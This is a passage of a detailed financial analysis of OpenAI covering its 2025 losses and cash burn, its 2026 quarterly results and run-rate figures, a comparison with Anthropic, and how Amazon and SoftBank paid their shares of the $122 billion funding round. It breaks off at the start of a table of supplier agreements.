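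It is harder to say whether the economics improved. Cost of revenue and marketing together barely changed, from $1.02 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to $1.01 in 2025. Gross margin rose because cost of revenue fell as a share of revenue, but marketing's share rose almost as much. OpenAI may have cut its running costs and spent the savings on advertising and salespeople, or it may have reclassified some of those costs as marketing.

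OpenAI's own adjusted gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, against a forecast of 46%, according to Muppidi's *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts*. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which draws on the same internal documents, reports that demand exceeded expectations and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. The adjusted margin was higher than the audited one in 2024 but lower in 2025, so the two measures must treat some large cost differently. Outsiders can't identify that cost without the notes to the accounts.

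Readers of Obsolete also objected that a start-up has to count the cost of winning customers, which is a fair point given that marketing spending rose fivefold. They also asked where the wear on the chips appears. OpenAI rents most of its chips, so its figures already include that cost in the rent.

### Can training be left out?

Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defend their companies' losses by looking at each model separately. A model that costs $3 billion to develop and then earns $5 billion after running costs has made $2 billion. But if the company spends $9 billion on a successor in the year it earns that $5 billion, it will report a loss of $4 billion. On this view the losses are an investment, and would stop if the company stopped building bigger models.

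Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI does not publish revenue by model, so they used the company's total revenue for those four months, about $6 billion. Inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that before OpenAI paid Microsoft its share of revenue. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. GPT-5 therefore did not earn back its development cost before OpenAI replaced it.

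The shortfall is larger under the audited figures. Sevilla and colleagues assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, but the audited figure is $19.18 billion. Scaling up their estimate for the four months of development in proportion gives a cost of about $6.7 billion. Applying the audited gross margin of 43% raises the gross profit to $2.6 billion, still well under half of that cost.

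The analysts acknowledge that four months of research is an arbitrary amount to assign to one model, since some of the work on GPT-5 drew on earlier models and some will help later ones. They also found about $4 billion of gross profit against more than $7 billion of development costs over a longer period, which included its successor GPT-5.2 and sales up to February 2026. The gap is proportionally smaller over the longer period, so the result depends partly on the period chosen.

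Still, the short life of the models seriously weakens Altman's argument. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months. If OpenAI stopped training new models, it would save money for a while and then probably lose customers to rivals that kept training. Training is therefore a regular cost of staying in business, even though accountants are right to leave it out of gross margin.

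Obsolete replies that a company can survive high fixed costs if its customers are profitable, because sales can outgrow those costs. To cover its 2025 spending on research, marketing and administration at a 43% gross margin, OpenAI would have needed about $62 billion of revenue, nearly five times what it had. Those costs are also not fixed, since OpenAI's compute spending is roughly tripling each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Revenue grew slightly faster than that in 2025, and would have to keep doing so for several years to cover the costs.

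### Why OpenAI used only $8 billion of cash

The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI burned about $8 billion in cash in 2025, far less than its operating loss of $20.92 billion. *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, reports a burn of $2.5 billion in the first half, when some of the largest expenses used no cash. That leaves about $5.5 billion for the second half.

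The *Financial Times* calculated a loss of about $8 billion for the year by leaving out the revaluation charge, pay in shares, Microsoft computing credits and other non-cash items. The credits let OpenAI use Microsoft's cloud without paying cash, but the services are still an expense in the accounts. Sevilla and colleagues put pay in shares at $6 billion, so the calculation can be roughly reconstructed.

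| 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.9 |
| Interest and other items (net gain) | − 2.1 |
| Pay in shares | − 6.0 |
| Microsoft credits and other non-cash costs | − 4.8 |
| Loss without non-cash items | about 8 |

The $4.8 billion is the amount needed to make the sum work, and no source reports it. It is plausible, though. The Decoder, citing TechCrunch, reports that credits covered much of OpenAI's training, while OpenAI paid for inference mostly in cash. A credit of $4.8 billion would be a little under half of Microsoft's research charge.

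TechSpot also gives the $8 billion figure, but attributes the whole difference between it and the $60.35 billion net loss to the revaluation. Removing the revaluation alone leaves a loss of $18.8 billion. The remaining difference of about $11 billion is mostly staff pay and computing that OpenAI actually used.

A loss that excludes non-cash items still differs slightly from cash burn. OpenAI owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion at the end of 2025, and any part of that debt that built up during the year would have reduced the burn. Equipment purchases and deposits would have increased it. These effects may have roughly cancelled out, which would explain why both figures are about $8 billion.

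In summer 2025, OpenAI predicted a $9 billion loss, Fortune (2025) reported. If that forecast left out pay in shares and Microsoft credits, the reconstruction implies that the company slightly beat it.

Cash burn matters most for the funding round because new investment has to cover it. But computing credits lowered the 2025 figure, and they run out. Without them, the same activity would have used perhaps $13 billion of cash. Paying staff in shares also saves cash, but OpenAI can keep doing that as long as staff want the shares.

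Sources also disagree about how much money OpenAI had left at the end of 2025. Zitron reports just over $50 billion of assets, including about $25 billion in cash. The Decoder reports roughly $40 billion in cash and cash equivalents. OpenAI received $41 billion from the funding round it completed that December and burned about $8 billion over the year, so it should have ended the year with about $33 billion more than it started with. Unless it made large acquisitions for cash, the higher figure is closer to what it had available, and the accounts probably list some of the money separately as short-term investments. More than half of the $40 billion came from SoftBank, which paid $22.5 billion five days before the end of the year.

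## The quarterly results of 2026

OpenAI's audited accounts end in December 2025. For 2026, outsiders have only the unaudited quarterly results that OpenAI gives its investors, some of which reach reporters.

OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and burned $3.7 billion in cash, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026). The shareholder documents behind that report also show an operating loss of $9.3 billion, according to 龙's *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (2026). Revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and almost 50% in the third, to $10 billion. Adjusted operating losses in those quarters were $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion, according to documents seen by the *Wall Street Journal* and cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

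The headline loss for the first quarter includes stock-based pay, but the losses for the two later quarters exclude it, so the three figures aren't directly comparable. The table below shows each quarter's loss with and without stock-based pay.

| $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Costs, leaving out pay in shares | 12.7 | 16.8 | 20.9 |
| **Adjusted operating loss** | about 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
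| Pay in shares | 2.3 | about 2.5 | 2.6 |
| **Operating loss** | 9.3 | about 12.6 | 13.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −123% | −150% | −109% |
| Operating margin | −163% | about −188% | −135% |

The third-quarter figure of $2.6 billion for stock-based pay comes from the *Journal*, as reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The second-quarter figure is an estimate that assumes this cost rose steadily. Costs equal revenue plus the adjusted loss.

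In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $22.4 billion and an operating loss of about $35 billion. It lost $1.58 for every dollar of revenue, almost the same as the $1.60 it lost in 2025. The third quarter was clearly better than that average, but much of the improvement since the spring was a recovery from a very poor second quarter.

The net loss for the first quarter was far larger, at more than $21.3 billion. About $12.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible interests and warrants, the same kind of charge that increased the 2025 net loss. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 therefore did not immediately end these charges.

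### Why the loss grew while the margin improved

OpenAI's operating margin, which is its operating profit or loss divided by revenue, improved between the second and third quarters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) reports that the company lost $1.50 on each dollar of sales in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Its total loss still rose by $0.8 billion because sales grew by about half.

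OpenAI's loss grew while its margin improved because its costs rose by more dollars than its revenue but by a smaller percentage. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion, or 49%, and costs grew by $4.1 billion, or 24%. Costs were two and a half times revenue in the second quarter, so the loss would have grown unless OpenAI had held cost growth to $3.3 billion, or 20%. Any cost growth between 20% and 49% would have increased the loss and improved the margin.

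Costs had also grown by $4.1 billion in the second quarter, but revenue had grown by only $1 billion. The margin improved in the third quarter because revenue grew faster, not because OpenAI slowed its spending.

If revenue kept growing by 49% a quarter and costs by 24%, OpenAI would break even on the adjusted measure after about four more quarters, in the autumn of 2027. That estimate depends heavily on continued revenue growth, which soon stopped.

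The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report, attributes OpenAI's third-quarter revenue growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and more emphasis on agents, which are AI systems that carry out work for a customer. According to 金融界, demand for recent models, including image models, raised API revenue, and some companies moved to OpenAI for something cheaper than Anthropic's Claude.

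### What the leaked results leave out

The revenue figures are probably accurate. The Information and Bloomberg both reported the $10 billion, and The Information's earlier figure for 2025 revenue matched the audited one.

The losses are harder to interpret because the adjusted loss may exclude more than pay in shares, the only exclusion that the *Journal*'s sources identified. Landymore gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the third quarter, which is exactly the adjusted loss plus pay in shares. That figure may come separately from OpenAI's documents, or it may just be the sum of those two numbers.

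The first-quarter documents list $3.5 billion in cost of revenue and $8.6 billion in research and development, which leaves about $2.9 billion for marketing and administration. Without a similar breakdown for the third quarter, an outsider can't tell where the extra $4.1 billion went, even if the total is correct. If it went on training, OpenAI could in principle cut back later. If it went on serving customers who had come for the lower prices, growth was expensive, and more growth of the same kind would help much less.

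The gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% a year earlier but below the audited margin of 43% for the whole of 2025. Either the margin had fallen since late 2025, or the quarterly documents define the cost of revenue differently from the audited accounts.

Cash burn in the first quarter was $5.6 billion less than the operating loss. Stock-based compensation explains $2.3 billion of that difference. OpenAI's forecast of a $45 billion cash burn for the year suggests that the gap has since closed or even reversed.

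### The dispute over $50 billion and $70 billion

On 29 September, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of July. On 8 October, the *Financial Times* reported that it was close to $50 billion. OpenAI's sales had not fallen that much in nine days, so the two figures must have measured different things.

*OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) summarizes reporters' accounts of where the higher number came from. The *Financial Times* attributed it to OpenAI's investors, who wanted to compare the company directly with Anthropic. A source told CNN that the number did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor, who made an estimate after hearing Friar say that the run rate had grown 70% during the quarter. By contrast, a Reuters story carried by KSL, *OpenAI's September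 annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, reports that OpenAI itself had indicated a figure approaching $70 billion at a separate investor event.

The comparison with Anthropic is difficult because the two companies record sales through cloud providers differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI, for some of its partner sales, records only its own share. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer. Mills's sources described the $70 billion as an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue, or restate it using Anthropic's method.

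That explanation is reasonable in principle, but the adjustment seems too large. It adds $20 billion, so cloud providers would have to be selling OpenAI's models at a rate of at least $20 billion a year. Judging by its 2025 payments to OpenAI, Microsoft sold perhaps $1.5 billion worth that year. Sales through partners have surely grown since, and other providers may now be selling the models too, but a thirteenfold increase would be surprising.

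The Information's account suggests a simpler explanation. In August, reporters had put the run rate at just over $40 billion. An investor who heard that it had grown 70% and applied this to $40 billion would get $68 billion, almost exactly the number Axios reported. That calculation would be wrong because the 70% was measured from the end of June, and much of the growth had already happened by mid-August. The August figure was also a little too high because it included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. No source confirms that the investor made this calculation.

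The day after the *Financial Times* story, Bloomberg reported another $70 billion figure, which was OpenAI's own forecast for the end of the year. The figures are easier to follow in order of the dates they describe.

| Date described | Annualised revenue | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2026 | over $40 billion | press reports, with some Microsoft revenue that had ended |
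| September 2026 | nearly $70 billion | disputed, probably an investor's estimate |
| End of September 2026 | nearly $50 billion | OpenAI, to its investors |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | people familiar with the results |
| End of December 2026 | $70 billion or more | OpenAI's forecast in October |

According to Landymore, OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will spend over a full year at their recent rate of use. Subscription revenue is fairly steady, but usage revenue can jump when a popular model comes out, and projecting it over a full year multiplies the jump. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September to a very good reception, so its end-of-September figure may reflect a peak in usage.

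### How $10 billion a quarter fits a $50 billion run rate

The two figures agree if sales rose steeply enough during the quarter, and Friar's growth rate makes it possible to test whether they did.

1. If the run rate was $50 billion at the end of September after growing 70%, it was about $29 billion at the end of June.
2. Steady growth from $29 billion to $50 billion gives an average run rate of about $39 billion over the quarter.
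3. A quarter of $39 billion is $9.7 billion, very close to the revenue that OpenAI reported.

The starting point is also plausible, because second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion is a pace of about $27 billion a year, and sales were growing. The $70 billion figure fails the same test, because it would imply a run rate of $41 billion in June and third-quarter revenue of almost $14 billion. It therefore can't have been a measure of OpenAI's revenue as OpenAI counts it.

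This agreement makes the $50 billion figure more credible, but all three numbers ultimately come from OpenAI. An error in how the company records sales would affect all of them, so the test would not detect it.

### Sales stall in the autumn

At the end of November the run rate was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below what OpenAI had planned. The *Journal* reported this on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter.

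The plan was probably the forecast of $70 billion by the end of the year. If the run rate had grown steadily from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months, it would have reached about $62.6 billion after two months, and $50 billion is 20% less than that. To meet the forecast from $50 billion, OpenAI would have to raise its run rate by 40% in December alone.

Quarterly revenue can rise even if the run rate stays flat. If sales stay at $50 billion a year until the end of December, OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, a rise of 25%, and its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion. The quarterly rise would come entirely from growth that had already happened by September. If costs rise by another $4.1 billion, the adjusted loss will be about $12.5 billion, and the margin will again improve slightly, to −100%.

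Insiders mainly blamed GPT-6.2, the successor to GPT-6. According to 东方财富网's *营收增长失速！OpenAI 11月年化收入500亿美元 比预期少20%* (2026), GPT-6 had greatly increased sales, but GPT-6.2 had a mixed public reception. One early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 but admired its ability to operate a computer. He preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. A disappointing model would hurt usage-based sales first, because developers can switch quickly.

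But spending by consumers also grew less than OpenAI expected, and most of them pay a flat monthly fee. ChatGPT had close to 100 million paying users in the third quarter, according to 金融界, and more than 100 million in early December, according to OpenAI. Unless the December figure was well above 100 million, the number had barely grown. A model's poor reputation among programmers seems unlikely to be the only reason for the weak growth.

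Competition is also a likely cause of the stall. Anthropic is a better candidate than Google or Amazon, since it was already strong among business customers and in coding. Coverage has also mentioned Google's Neon model and Amazon's Ergo, but Neon came out in late November and Ergo in the first days of December, too late to explain a stall that covers October and November. They are more of a threat to OpenAI's sales in the months ahead.

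The price cuts may also have contributed to the stall. They helped in the third quarter by attracting customers from more expensive rivals, but once those customers have switched, OpenAI is left with the lower prices. This is a guess, because Bloomberg's sources credited the cuts with the summer's growth and insiders did not name them as a cause of the stall.

Two months is a short period, and the September figure may have been unusually high. If so, underlying sales could have kept growing slowly while the run rate stayed flat. This would be better for OpenAI than a real halt, but it would also mean that third-quarter growth was weaker than it looked.

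### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not deny the report. It told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business" and pointed to its enterprise sales, advertising and security products.

Enterprise is by far the most important of these. OpenAI said that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter, and Brockman said in early November that enterprise customers now supplied most of its revenue, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). If they supplied half of the $50 billion run rate, the enterprise run rate was about $25 billion at the end of September and $12.5 billion at the end of June. The June figure would be 43% of the total at the time, consistent with the share of more than 40% that OpenAI reported in March. On these numbers, enterprise customers accounted for about $12.5 billion of the quarter's $21 billion increase,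 and consumers for the rest.

This growth was strong, but it all came before the stall. The *Journal*'s sources said that enterprise spending, like consumer spending, then rose less than planned. OpenAI's reply gives no figure for enterprise revenue in October or November.

Advertising had reached a run rate of $3 billion by early December, up from $1 billion in August. The December figure is extrapolated from a single busy shopping day, so it overstates typical sales, yet it is only 6% of the company's run rate. If the total stayed at $50 billion while advertising added $2 billion, other revenue must have fallen by the same amount. However, the total is a round number, and rounding could easily account for a difference of that size.

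OpenAI gave no revenue figure for its security products, which it sells through a programme called Daybreak. It is preparing new models for this market and told the *Journal* that it saw "significant new commercial opportunities" there.

### The comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in a securities filing on 2 November, ahead of its share offering. Quarterly figures in such filings are often unaudited too, but the company is legally liable for them and must define the measures it uses.

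| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 49% | 47% |
| Costs, including pay in shares | $23.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |

OpenAI had $7 billion less revenue than Anthropic and spent $6 billion more. Including pay in shares, OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion and Anthropic's was $567 million. OpenAI's more familiar loss of $10.9 billion excludes that pay, so comparing it with Anthropic's $567 million loss understates the gap. Excluding pay in shares, Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion.

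Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud providers as revenue, which makes its revenue look larger, but the effect is small. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and that these sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. If both figures still held in the third quarter, leaving out the partners' cut would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 8%, to $15.6 billion, which is still more than 50% higher than OpenAI's. Its operating loss would not change, because the partners' cut would be removed from both revenue and costs.

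Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter, with revenue of $11.5 billion against OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% that quarter, so its first-quarter revenue must have been about $4.7 billion, a billion less than OpenAI's. By the third quarter the two companies were growing at almost the same rate, though the gap in dollars kept widening.

Anthropic may not stay this close to breaking even. Its November filing disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). In September, Axios cited $518 billion of cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations from an earlier prospectus. The two totals may not cover exactly the same things, but new deals probably explain most of the increase. Anthropic's operating results do not yet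 include this spending.

OpenAI's computing commitments are smaller than Anthropic's, at about $750 billion by the end of the decade according to the *Journal*, but larger relative to its sales. At the pace of the third quarter, OpenAI would need almost 19 years of revenue to cover its commitments, and Anthropic would need about 13. These ratios are rough because the totals come from different kinds of sources and may run for different periods. Neither company could meet its commitments without much higher sales or a great deal of outside money.

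## Investors' filings and how the $122 billion was paid

Three companies promised 90% of the $122 billion in OpenAI's March round.

| Investor | Committed | When payment was due |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion on 31 March 2026, and $35 billion later, on certain conditions |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | unconfirmed |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion each on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026 |
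| Others | about $12 billion | unconfirmed |

OpenAI announced the first $110 billion, from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, on 27 February, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Another $12 billion or so followed by the end of March. Microsoft had not joined by 27 February, so its contribution must be part of that $12 billion. Individuals invested more than $3 billion of it, which leaves at most about $9 billion from Microsoft and the other late investors.

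### What had arrived by the end of March

Amazon had paid its first $15 billion when OpenAI announced the full round on 31 March, according to Amazon's first-quarter report (2026). SoftBank paid $10 billion on 1 April. These are the only payments confirmed to have been made by 1 April, and they total about a fifth of the round.

SoftBank had scheduled another $20 billion for July and October. The remaining $35 billion from Amazon had no fixed date, and under some circumstances Amazon would never have had to pay it.

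### Amazon's commitment letter

Amazon published the contract behind the $35 billion, *Equity Commitment* (2026), with some passages blacked out. In it, an Amazon subsidiary agrees to buy 50,895,254 preferred shares in OpenAI for $34,999,999,447.98, or $687.69 a share, the same price Amazon paid for its first $15 billion of shares.

Until OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, Amazon could buy some or all of these shares whenever it liked. Two events would oblige it to buy all that were left:

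- If a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred, Amazon had to pay within five business days of receiving notice from OpenAI. Amazon redacted the definition of this event.
- If OpenAI planned to list its shares in the United States, Amazon had to pay four weeks after OpenAI told it so, or five business days after OpenAI published its prospectus, whichever was later.

OpenAI had to give notice of a listing at least six weeks before it expected one, so Amazon's money would normally have arrived before the shares began trading. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the summary filed with the letter, is less exact and makes Amazon's obligation to pay conditional on OpenAI completing a listing.

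The fixed price favoured Amazon. If OpenAI's shares had risen to $1,000, Amazon could still have bought them for $687.69 and gained almost $16 billion. If they had fallen to $400, Amazon could have waited, and it would not have had to buy without a milestone or a listing. The letter also gave Amazon some protection if OpenAI later sold shares at a lower price, because any adjustment owed to existing holders of the same preferred shares would also apply to those Amazon had not yet bought.

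In return, OpenAI gained a buyer for $35 billion of shares if it went public, even in a weak market. That commitment was valuable to a company planning to list, but much less useful as a source of cash before then.

Amazon could also refuse to pay if OpenAI was bankrupt, had agreed to sell itself or lacked the necessary regulatory approvals. Three further conditions are redacted, two about commercial agreements and one about a "Specified Event". That event must be something that can end, since the letter also has a term for its termination.

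The whole commitment would expire on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies ended their joint collaboration agreement, under which Amazon offers services that use OpenAI's models. That agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how easily either side could leave it. Amazon's press release had said the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months", but the letter allowed almost three years.

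If the conditions were met, OpenAI had a strong claim. Amazon's parent company guaranteed the subsidiary's payment, and OpenAI could ask a Delaware court to order Amazon to buy the shares instead of suing for damages. The main uncertainty was whether the conditions would be met, and Amazon redacted the most important ones, describing the missing text as private and "not material". That text may not be material to Amazon's shareholders, but it was the most important part of the letter for anyone trying to work out how much money OpenAI could count on.

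### Was the trigger artificial general intelligence?

Some reports stated as fact that the hidden milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, said OpenAI had to achieve AGI or go public before Amazon would owe the full $50 billion. James, in Tom's Hardware, also gave the condition as a public listing or an "AGI breakthrough".

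The published letter doesn't confirm this. Its definition of a Mandatory Funding Event is redacted, and Amazon's summary refers to "specified milestones" without naming any. Earlier coverage was more cautious. The Information reported in February that the conditions could include AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, and GeekWire described the idea as speculation.

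The speculation could still be correct, because reporters may have spoken to people who had read the full contract. GeekWire cites a remark by Altman as a sign that it is wrong, but the remark does not rule it out. Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." He was talking about deals that end when OpenAI reaches AGI, whereas the clause that reporters described would trigger a payment.

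The letter gave OpenAI two business days to report the event and Amazon five to pay. Those deadlines are workable only if both companies can agree on the day the event happened, which is weak evidence against a vague definition. The companies could have defined AGI precisely, for example as a score on a test or a level of profit. An AGI trigger is therefore plausible, but it is not a known term of the deal.

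### Amazon pays without a trigger

Amazon paid the whole $35 billion by the end of July. PYMNTS, reporting on Amazon's filing of 31 July, lists payments of $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and $21.3 billion after 30 June. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* cites a *Financial Times* report that the last of the money reached OpenAI in the final week of July and that neither trigger had been met.

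Calcbench was right that Amazon did not have to pay more than $15 billion without a trigger, but Amazon paid the remaining $35 billion early anyway. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. If Amazon had waited for a listing, OpenAI would probably not have received the $35 billion before 2027.

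Amazon did not explain why it paid. The decision is slightly odd on purely financial grounds, because an investor that can buy at a fixed price until the end of 2028 usually gains by waiting. In the meantime, the investor keeps the use of its cash and can still decide not to buy.

According to the *Financial Times*' sources, Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had held nearly exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud services, and had earlier considered legal action over OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. The new contract allowed Amazon to supply those services too.

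This fits the terms of the letter. A dispute with Microsoft might have ended the collaboration agreement, and with it the $35 billion commitment. But it explains Amazon's hurry less well than its willingness to pay. Amazon may also have wanted OpenAI, a large cloud customer, to have plenty of cash, or wanted a bigger stake before OpenAI's price rose. The last motive is less convincing, since the letter had already fixed Amazon's price.

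It is also unclear why Amazon split the money into $13.7 billion and $21.3 billion. Under the letter, if the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares, it could buy those first and the rest later. That could produce an uneven split, but Amazon was also free to choose any amounts.

Amazon almost certainly paid in cash. The parent company's guarantee required payment in US currency, so Amazon could not have met its obligation with free use of its data centres. It can't easily sell the shares, however. They will convert to ordinary shares if OpenAI lists, but Amazon expects a lock-up, a period after the listing in which it may not sell, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*.

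At the round's valuation of $852 billion, $50 billion buys 5.9% of OpenAI. The *Financial Times* put Amazon's stake at about 5%, and Amazon declined to comment. The newspaper may have rounded down or used a different count of shares.

The same calculation gives a figure close to the stake of about 13% that SoftBank reports. SoftBank's earlier stake of about 11% would shrink to 9.4% as OpenAI issued new shares, and another $30 billion would add 3.5 percentage points, for a total of 12.9%.

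### SoftBank's three tranches

SoftBank's $30 billion was much more predictable than Amazon's $35 billion. SoftBank agreed to pay on three fixed dates, subject only to customary closing conditions. A listing could bring the July and October payments forward. Part of SoftBank's 2025 investment had depended on OpenAI reorganising.

SoftBank borrowed to make the payments. On 27 March it arranged a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term financing. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three Japanese banks agreed to lend up to $40 billion until 25 March 2027, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The banks asked for no collateral, although SoftBank's credit rating is below investment grade.

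SoftBank drew $10 billion from this loan to pay OpenAI on 1 April (*Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026) and another $10 billion on 1 July (*Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026).

SoftBank drew $30 billion of the $40 billion loan and used $20 billion of that for the two tranches. The other $10 billion probably went towards an older debt. 9fin, a news service covering debt markets, reported that SoftBank would also use the loan to repay part of the $15 billion it had borrowed in connection with buying Ampere Computing, a chip designer.

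SoftBank made the last payment on 1 October, this time using foreign-currency bonds it had announced on 24 September, according to 钛媒体's *软银完成对OpenAI追加投资最后一笔100亿美元，累计投资达646亿美元*. SoftBank's November results confirmed all three payments, which brought its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

### What repaid the bridge loan

By early September SoftBank had repaid $4.1 billion of the $30 billion it had drawn. It then decided to repay the remaining $25.9 billion on 15 September, six months early, according to SoftBank's *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026). SoftBank's November results confirmed that it had repaid the loan and cancelled the rest of the facility.

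SoftBank's notice does not name the source of the money. The bonds that paid for the October tranche can't be the answer, because SoftBank announced them nine days after the repayment date. Two other loans are likelier sources:

- In the week before the repayment, SoftBank secured a two-year loan of $11.87 billion from around 20 banks. Business Standard, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes its purpose as supporting the OpenAI investment.
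- SoftBank had also recently arranged a $10 billion margin loan, meaning a loan secured on shares, with its OpenAI stake as the collateral.

Together these come to $21.87 billion, about $4 billion less than the $25.9 billion SoftBank owed. SoftBank could easily have covered the difference, since Bloomberg counted about $37 billion of bonds and loans it had raised so far in 2026, including the $11.87 billion.

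Another possible source is a $25 billion loan facility secured on SoftBank's shares in Arm, the British chip designer. The facility appears in the headline of Insider Monkey's *SoftBank Is Raising $11 Billion for OpenAI*. It would nearly cover the repayment, but nothing confirms that SoftBank used it for this.

The most likely account is that SoftBank replaced most of the bridge loan with longer-term debt. It had planned to do so from the start, and The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake* describes a five-month search for replacement funding. If the margin loan was part of that funding, SoftBank pledged OpenAI shares as collateral to repay money it had borrowed to invest in the company.

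SoftBank's debt does not put the money OpenAI has already received at risk, because OpenAI sold shares to SoftBank and does not owe SoftBank's lenders anything. The debt matters more for whether SoftBank could afford to invest on this scale again.

### Nvidia, Microsoft and the remaining $42 billion

Nvidia committed $30 billion, the same amount as SoftBank, but it is unconfirmed when it paid, whether it paid in full and whether it paid in cash. The amount, dates and form of Microsoft's payment are also unconfirmed.

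The form of payment matters because Microsoft has supported OpenAI partly through computing credits in the past. OpenAI can spend credits only on services from the supplier that issued them, so they can't cover wages or other suppliers' bills as cash can.

Funds and individuals usually pay when a round closes, so most of their money probably reached OpenAI around the end of March. The timing of Nvidia's payment is harder to guess because the other two large investors paid in stages.

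The table below lists the payments in order. OpenAI had received at least $80 billion, about two-thirds of the round, by 1 October. It may well have received much more, depending mainly on how much Nvidia had paid by then.

| Date in 2026 | Investor | Amount | Confirmed total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 March | Amazon | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion | Amazon's first-quarter report |
| 1 April | SoftBank | $10.0 billion | $25.0 billion | SoftBank's notice |
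| April to June | Amazon | $13.7 billion | $38.7 billion | Amazon's July filing, as reported by PYMNTS |
| 1 July | SoftBank | $10.0 billion | $48.7 billion | SoftBank's notice |
| July | Amazon | $21.3 billion | $70.0 billion | Amazon's July filing, as reported by PYMNTS |
| 1 October | SoftBank | $10.0 billion | $80.0 billion | SoftBank's announcement and November results, as reported by 钛媒体 and 每经网 |
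| Unconfirmed | Nvidia | up to $30 billion | – | commitment only |
| Unconfirmed | Microsoft, other institutions and individuals | up to about $12 billion | – | commitment only |

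## Suppliers' contracts and what OpenAI has promised to buy

By October 2026 OpenAI had received at least $80 billion of the March round. It had promised its suppliers several times as much, though the exact multiple depends on what counts as a promise. In April PitchBook (2026) put OpenAI's infrastructure obligations at more than $1.15 trillion and listed them by supplier. The listed amounts add up to $1.25 trillion, apparently because the total omits the $100 billion that OpenAI had added to its Amazon contract in February. The list mixes signed contracts with outside estimates, and one entry is money that a supplier planned to pay OpenAI, so neither figure is the amount OpenAI owes.

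### The main agreements

The table gives each agreement as the companies announced it, or as reporters and analysts first described it, in 2025 and early 2026.

| Supplier | Amount | Capacity | Period | OpenAI shares held by the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
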